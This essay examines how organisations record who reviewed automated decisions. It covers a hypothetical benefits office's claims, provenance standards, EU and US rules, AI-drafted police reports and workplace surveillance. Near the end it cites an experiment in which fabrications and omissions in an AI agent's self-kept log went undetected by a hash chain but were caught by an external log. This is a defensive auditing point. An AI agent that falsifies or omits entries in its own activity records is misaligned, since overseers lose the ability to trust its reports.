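Brandes's format lists a model's output with the evidence and separately records who or what adopted it and under which rule. The entry for claim 414 does this, but it would be better if it also answered two of Brandes's other questions: where and on what grounds someone can challenge the outcome, and what the outcome does not establish. The entry would then state that nobody found the claimant dishonest, which matters if another agency later sees the refusal.

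The office should also make the entry when the outcome takes effect. Brandes proposes an automatic check that flags records made more than 24 hours later, because a reader can't easily distinguish a late explanation from a rationalisation. A late explanation could also be a false memory, as in the 1998 experiment with pilots.

### Wrong entries in statistics and training data

False attributions cause trouble even if no claimant complains. Suppose the office shortens its deadline, and 220 more claims a day lapse, including ten that reviewers would have changed, so overrides fall from 30 to 20 per 1,000 cases. If the records count lapses as agreement, a manager could easily conclude that the model had improved.

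The office may also use its recorded outcomes as the correct answers when it tests a replacement model. Suppose reviewers were right in all 120 cases where they opened the evidence, and the current model was wrong in 88 of the other 880.

| | Matches the recorded outcomes | Actually right |
|---|---|---|
| Current model | 97.0% | 88.2% |
| A perfect model | 91.2% | 100% |

The perfect model gets the lower score because the records treat the current model's 88 unexamined errors as correct answers. An office that relied on this test would keep the worse model.

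A new model trained on the same records could repeat the errors. Suppose the current model wrongly recommended refusing 40 claims from self-employed people. Reviewers opened five of these claims and paid them, and the other 35 were refused without being opened. The new model would learn from 35 refusals and five payments, so it would probably keep recommending refusal for such claims.

If records had a field for which evidence the reviewer opened, the office could leave out the 880 unexamined cases. That would remove the copied errors but leave a skewed sample, because reviewers tend to open claims that look odd. Blind second reviews of a random sample would be a better source of correct answers.

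### The lapsed claim in W3C PROV

Organisations that exchange records need common terms for who did what. PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard, describes how something came about in terms of things, activities and the agents responsible for them. An agent can be a person, an organisation or software. The table maps claim 414 to three PROV relations.

| PROV relation | What it connects | Claim 414 |
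|---|---|---|
| Attribution | A thing and an agent | The refusal and the case system |
| Association | An activity and the agent responsible for it, with an optional plan | The 17:00 deadline run and the case system, following lapse rule 3 |
| Acting on behalf of | An agent and the agent it acts for | The case system and the head of claims |

In PROV's notation, the entry could look like this:

```
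wasAttributedTo(refusal-414, case-system)
wasAssociatedWith(deadline-run-414, case-system, lapse-rule-3)
actedOnBehalfOf(case-system, head-of-claims, deadline-run-414)
```

Because of the third line, the chain of responsibility doesn't end with the software. Under W3C's definition of delegation, an agent who has another act on their behalf "retains some responsibility for the outcome of the delegated work", so the head of claims remains partly responsible for a refusal she never saw.

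PROV can also distinguish claim 412 from claim 413. Malik is associated with both submissions, but only the one for claim 412 used the payslips as well as the recommendation.

The standard doesn't require an office to record any of this. According to W3C's *Prov Mappings*, the agent and the plan in an association are optional, so a valid entry could omit the lapse rule. PROV also has no term for a pre-selected outcome, so the office would have to add one. An entry that falsely associated Malik with the deadline run would also be valid.

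### Signatures with a stated meaning

American rules for drug makers and other companies regulated by the Food and Drug Administration already require a signed electronic record to show what the signature means, as well as the signer's name and the time. Part 11 of Title 21, quoted in eCFR's *Signature manifestations*, gives the examples "review, approval, responsibility, or authorship". With such labels, Malik's signature could be marked "review and approval" on claim 412 and only "approval" on claim 413.

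Inspectors may take this requirement seriously. A reader of the trade magazine BioPharm International described an auditor who objected to documents that listed the names and titles of up to ten reviewers but not what each was responsible for reviewing. Cummings's doubts about shared responsibility also apply to such documents.

Part 11 also requires that changes to a record not obscure what it showed before (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014). If a manager later changed claim 413 from "refuse" to "pay", both outcomes would have to remain visible.

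But a signature's stated meaning is only as reliable as the process that assigns it. If software attached "review" to every signature, the records for claims 412 and 413 would look the same again.

### The automation field in an EU database

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give reasons when they remove or restrict content. *Automated Transparency* (2024) explains that Article 24(5) also requires them to submit these decisions and reasons to a database managed by the European Commission. By November 2026, the database listed more than 4.7 billion statements of reasons.

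One field shows whether the decision was fully automated, partly automated or not automated. But the field doesn't distinguish between partly automated decisions, so the same value could describe a moderator who studied a flagged post or one who clicked "remove" without looking at it.

*The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) found that platforms also fill in the form differently, especially its mandatory and optional fields. A higher share of "automated" entries on one platform may therefore partly reflect how it completes the form.

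Brandes applied the ten questions to the database's 35 fields and found full answers to four, partial answers to two and none to the other four, which include how to challenge the decision. Platforms must give users that information directly, but the public database has no field for it. Brandes graded "Who or what decided?" as fully answered because every statement names the platform and has an answer in the automation field. The first grade was partial, since the fields don't identify a role or team within the platform. For a review office, the lower grade would be fairer, because naming only the platform is equivalent to writing "benefits office" on all 1,000 cases.

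Brandes then looked at 25 real statements, each from a different platform. A language model graded them and Brandes checked the grades. In 18 of the statements, no free text explained why the content broke the rule. Under a stricter reading, the count was 24. Brandes concluded that requiring a field gets it filled in but doesn't ensure that the entry provides the required information. One platform had entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts. Another said it had copied the date of its decision into the field for the content's date so it could upload the form.

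The sample is small and mostly from a single day, so the proportions could easily differ across the whole database. Still, the examples suggest that an office that makes "reason" a mandatory field may not get useful reasons.

### Logging under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to keep any logs they control for at least six months.

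Zhao points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) that Article 12 of the EU AI Act doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim, such as "a person approves every external email". The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as live face recognition. The log must identify the people who verified a match, though their names don't show how carefully they compared the faces.

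Technical standards may fill some of the gaps. In September 2026, an international standard on AI logging was at the final-draft stage, and a European one was awaiting approval. Until they are final, an office that wants to log what a reviewer opened will have to specify this itself.

### Labels on AI-generated health records

A doctor who reads a patient's record may need to know whether AI wrote part of it and whether a colleague checked that part. HL7, which sets standards for health data, has drafted a guide to recording this in FHIR, its format for exchanging health records. The guide, *AI Transparency on FHIR*, uses the code AIAST to mark information that AI helped to produce or alter.

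The code doesn't show whether a clinician reviewed the information, so HL7 added other codes for such details. A fuller provenance record can also identify the model, its inputs and its outputs.

HL7 requires the label from anyone following the guide, but doesn't require a provenance record in every case. A doctor can therefore always tell that AI was involved, but may not be able to tell whether anyone checked its work. The guide went out for ballot in January 2026, and these requirements may change before the final version.

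### Keeping the first draft of a police report

Some American police officers start their reports from a draft written by an AI tool such as Axon's Draft One. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025) describes how the software processes the audio from an officer's body camera and writes a first draft, which the officer must review and finalise. The draft works much like a pre-selected outcome, because each sentence stays in the report unless the officer changes it.

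California's SB 524 took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 524*, a police report written with AI must identify the program and disclose that AI wrote some or all of it. The officer must sign to verify that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true. The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the AI and which footage it processed.

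The EFF, a digital rights group that supported the bill, argues that the first draft lets judges and defence lawyers see which parts the officer wrote. The group had accused companies of deliberately building the technology to obscure this.

The software's draft is less helpful for sentences the officer left unchanged. Suppose the software writes that a suspect "reached towards his waistband", and the signed report keeps that sentence. The officer may have remembered the movement or may have skimmed past the sentence. A defence lawyer who knows the software wrote it first could at least ask about it.

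An earlier version of the bill, as reproduced by LegiPlex, required the program to keep every change to the report and the audit trail to identify who made each one. The final law dropped both requirements. If a supervisor removes a sentence about an officer's use of force, comparing the draft with the report will show the removal but not who made it.

### Requirements, standards and proposals

The texts differ in legal force and in how much they reveal about a default.

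| Text | Status | What was pre-selected | Whether the reviewer looked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part 11 of Title 21 | In force for certain records regulated by the Food and Drug Administration | No field required | Only through the signature's stated meaning |
| Digital Services Act database | In force | No field | No field |
| California SB 524 | In force since January 2026 | The AI's first draft | Only through the officer's signed statement |
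| EU AI Act, Articles 12 and 26 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Not specified | Not specified |
| W3C PROV | Voluntary standard | Users can add a term | Can list the items used |
| HL7 guide | Draft standard | The AI's output, if there is a provenance record | Optional codes |
| Brandes's ten questions | Proposal | The model's output, as evidence | The material considered |

None of these texts requires an organisation to identify the person who set a default. The entry for claim 414 identifies that person, which is more than current law requires.

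### Who gets the blame

The entry for claim 413 could end Malik's career if the refusal was wrong and the claimant lost her home, because the office would have written proof that Malik accepted the refusal without opening the evidence.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the way people with little control over an automated system take the blame when it fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. A more detailed log could make this worse if it records every click by the caseworker but nothing her managers did.

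The entry should therefore include the conditions of the review. If the entry for claim 413 listed Malik's workload that day and named the people who set that workload and chose "refuse" as the default, an investigator could question them as well as Malik.

Those names are useful only if somebody acts on them. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) distinguishes answerability, where someone has to explain a decision, from accountability, where the explanation can lead to a correction or a sanction. If a record can change nothing, "the name is decoration", as when an office lists the head of claims on 180 lapsed cases a day but never asks her to reconsider the rule.

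### Surveillance and token edits

A log of what reviewers open also records how they work. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) asked 100 people who worked with or managed algorithmic systems about record-keeping. Forty-seven percent said their organisations used records to monitor or improve staff performance, and 23 people reported that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. Some respondents described colleagues becoming depressed or less focused.

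Of the 58 survey respondents who said record-keeping had changed their organisation, 50 called the changes positive. But the survey included people who managed these systems, and managers may see the benefits more readily than the staff they monitor.

An office can reduce the intrusion by logging which documents a reviewer opened and leaving out keystrokes and mouse movements. It can also replace names with codes in routine statistics and keep the log out of performance reviews. A ban on ever identifying reviewers would go too far, because the office might then never discover that one person accepts every recommendation unread.

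Staff who know what a log measures can also act just to satisfy the measure. One respondent described people making mass changes to records to meet their performance targets, then reversing them after the audit. A caseworker could likewise open and close each payslip, and a police officer could reword a few sentences of an AI draft. Targets would encourage this. If managers required reviewers to open the evidence in 90 percent of cases, reviewers would probably do so but read little more than before.

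### Checking the log against another record

Some false entries come from the software or from whoever controls it. Brandes wrote a sample record in which annotators had disagreed about a label, then altered it to show that they had all agreed. The false version passed every automatic check because the checks could only compare the record with itself.

A hash chain can detect later changes to a log, but it can't detect entries that were false from the start or never recorded. Zhao cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an AI agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain flagged none of them, while a separate log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

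The benefits office could get a second record from the server that stores its payslips, provided another team runs that server. If the case system shows that Malik opened the payslips for claim 412, the server's log should show that they were sent to her. Comparing the two records would expose a case system that marks evidence as "opened" whenever the form loads, but not a reviewer who opened the payslips without reading them.

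For that reason, the field should be called "opened", not "reviewed". Zhao makes a similar point about approvals of an agent's actions, where even complete records can't show what the approver understood. An entry of "none" is usually more informative, though Malik might have seen the payslips on paper or during an earlier claim.

To find out whether reviewers read the evidence they open, the office could add a payslip in another person's name to a test case and count how many of the reviewers who open the payslip notice the wrong name.
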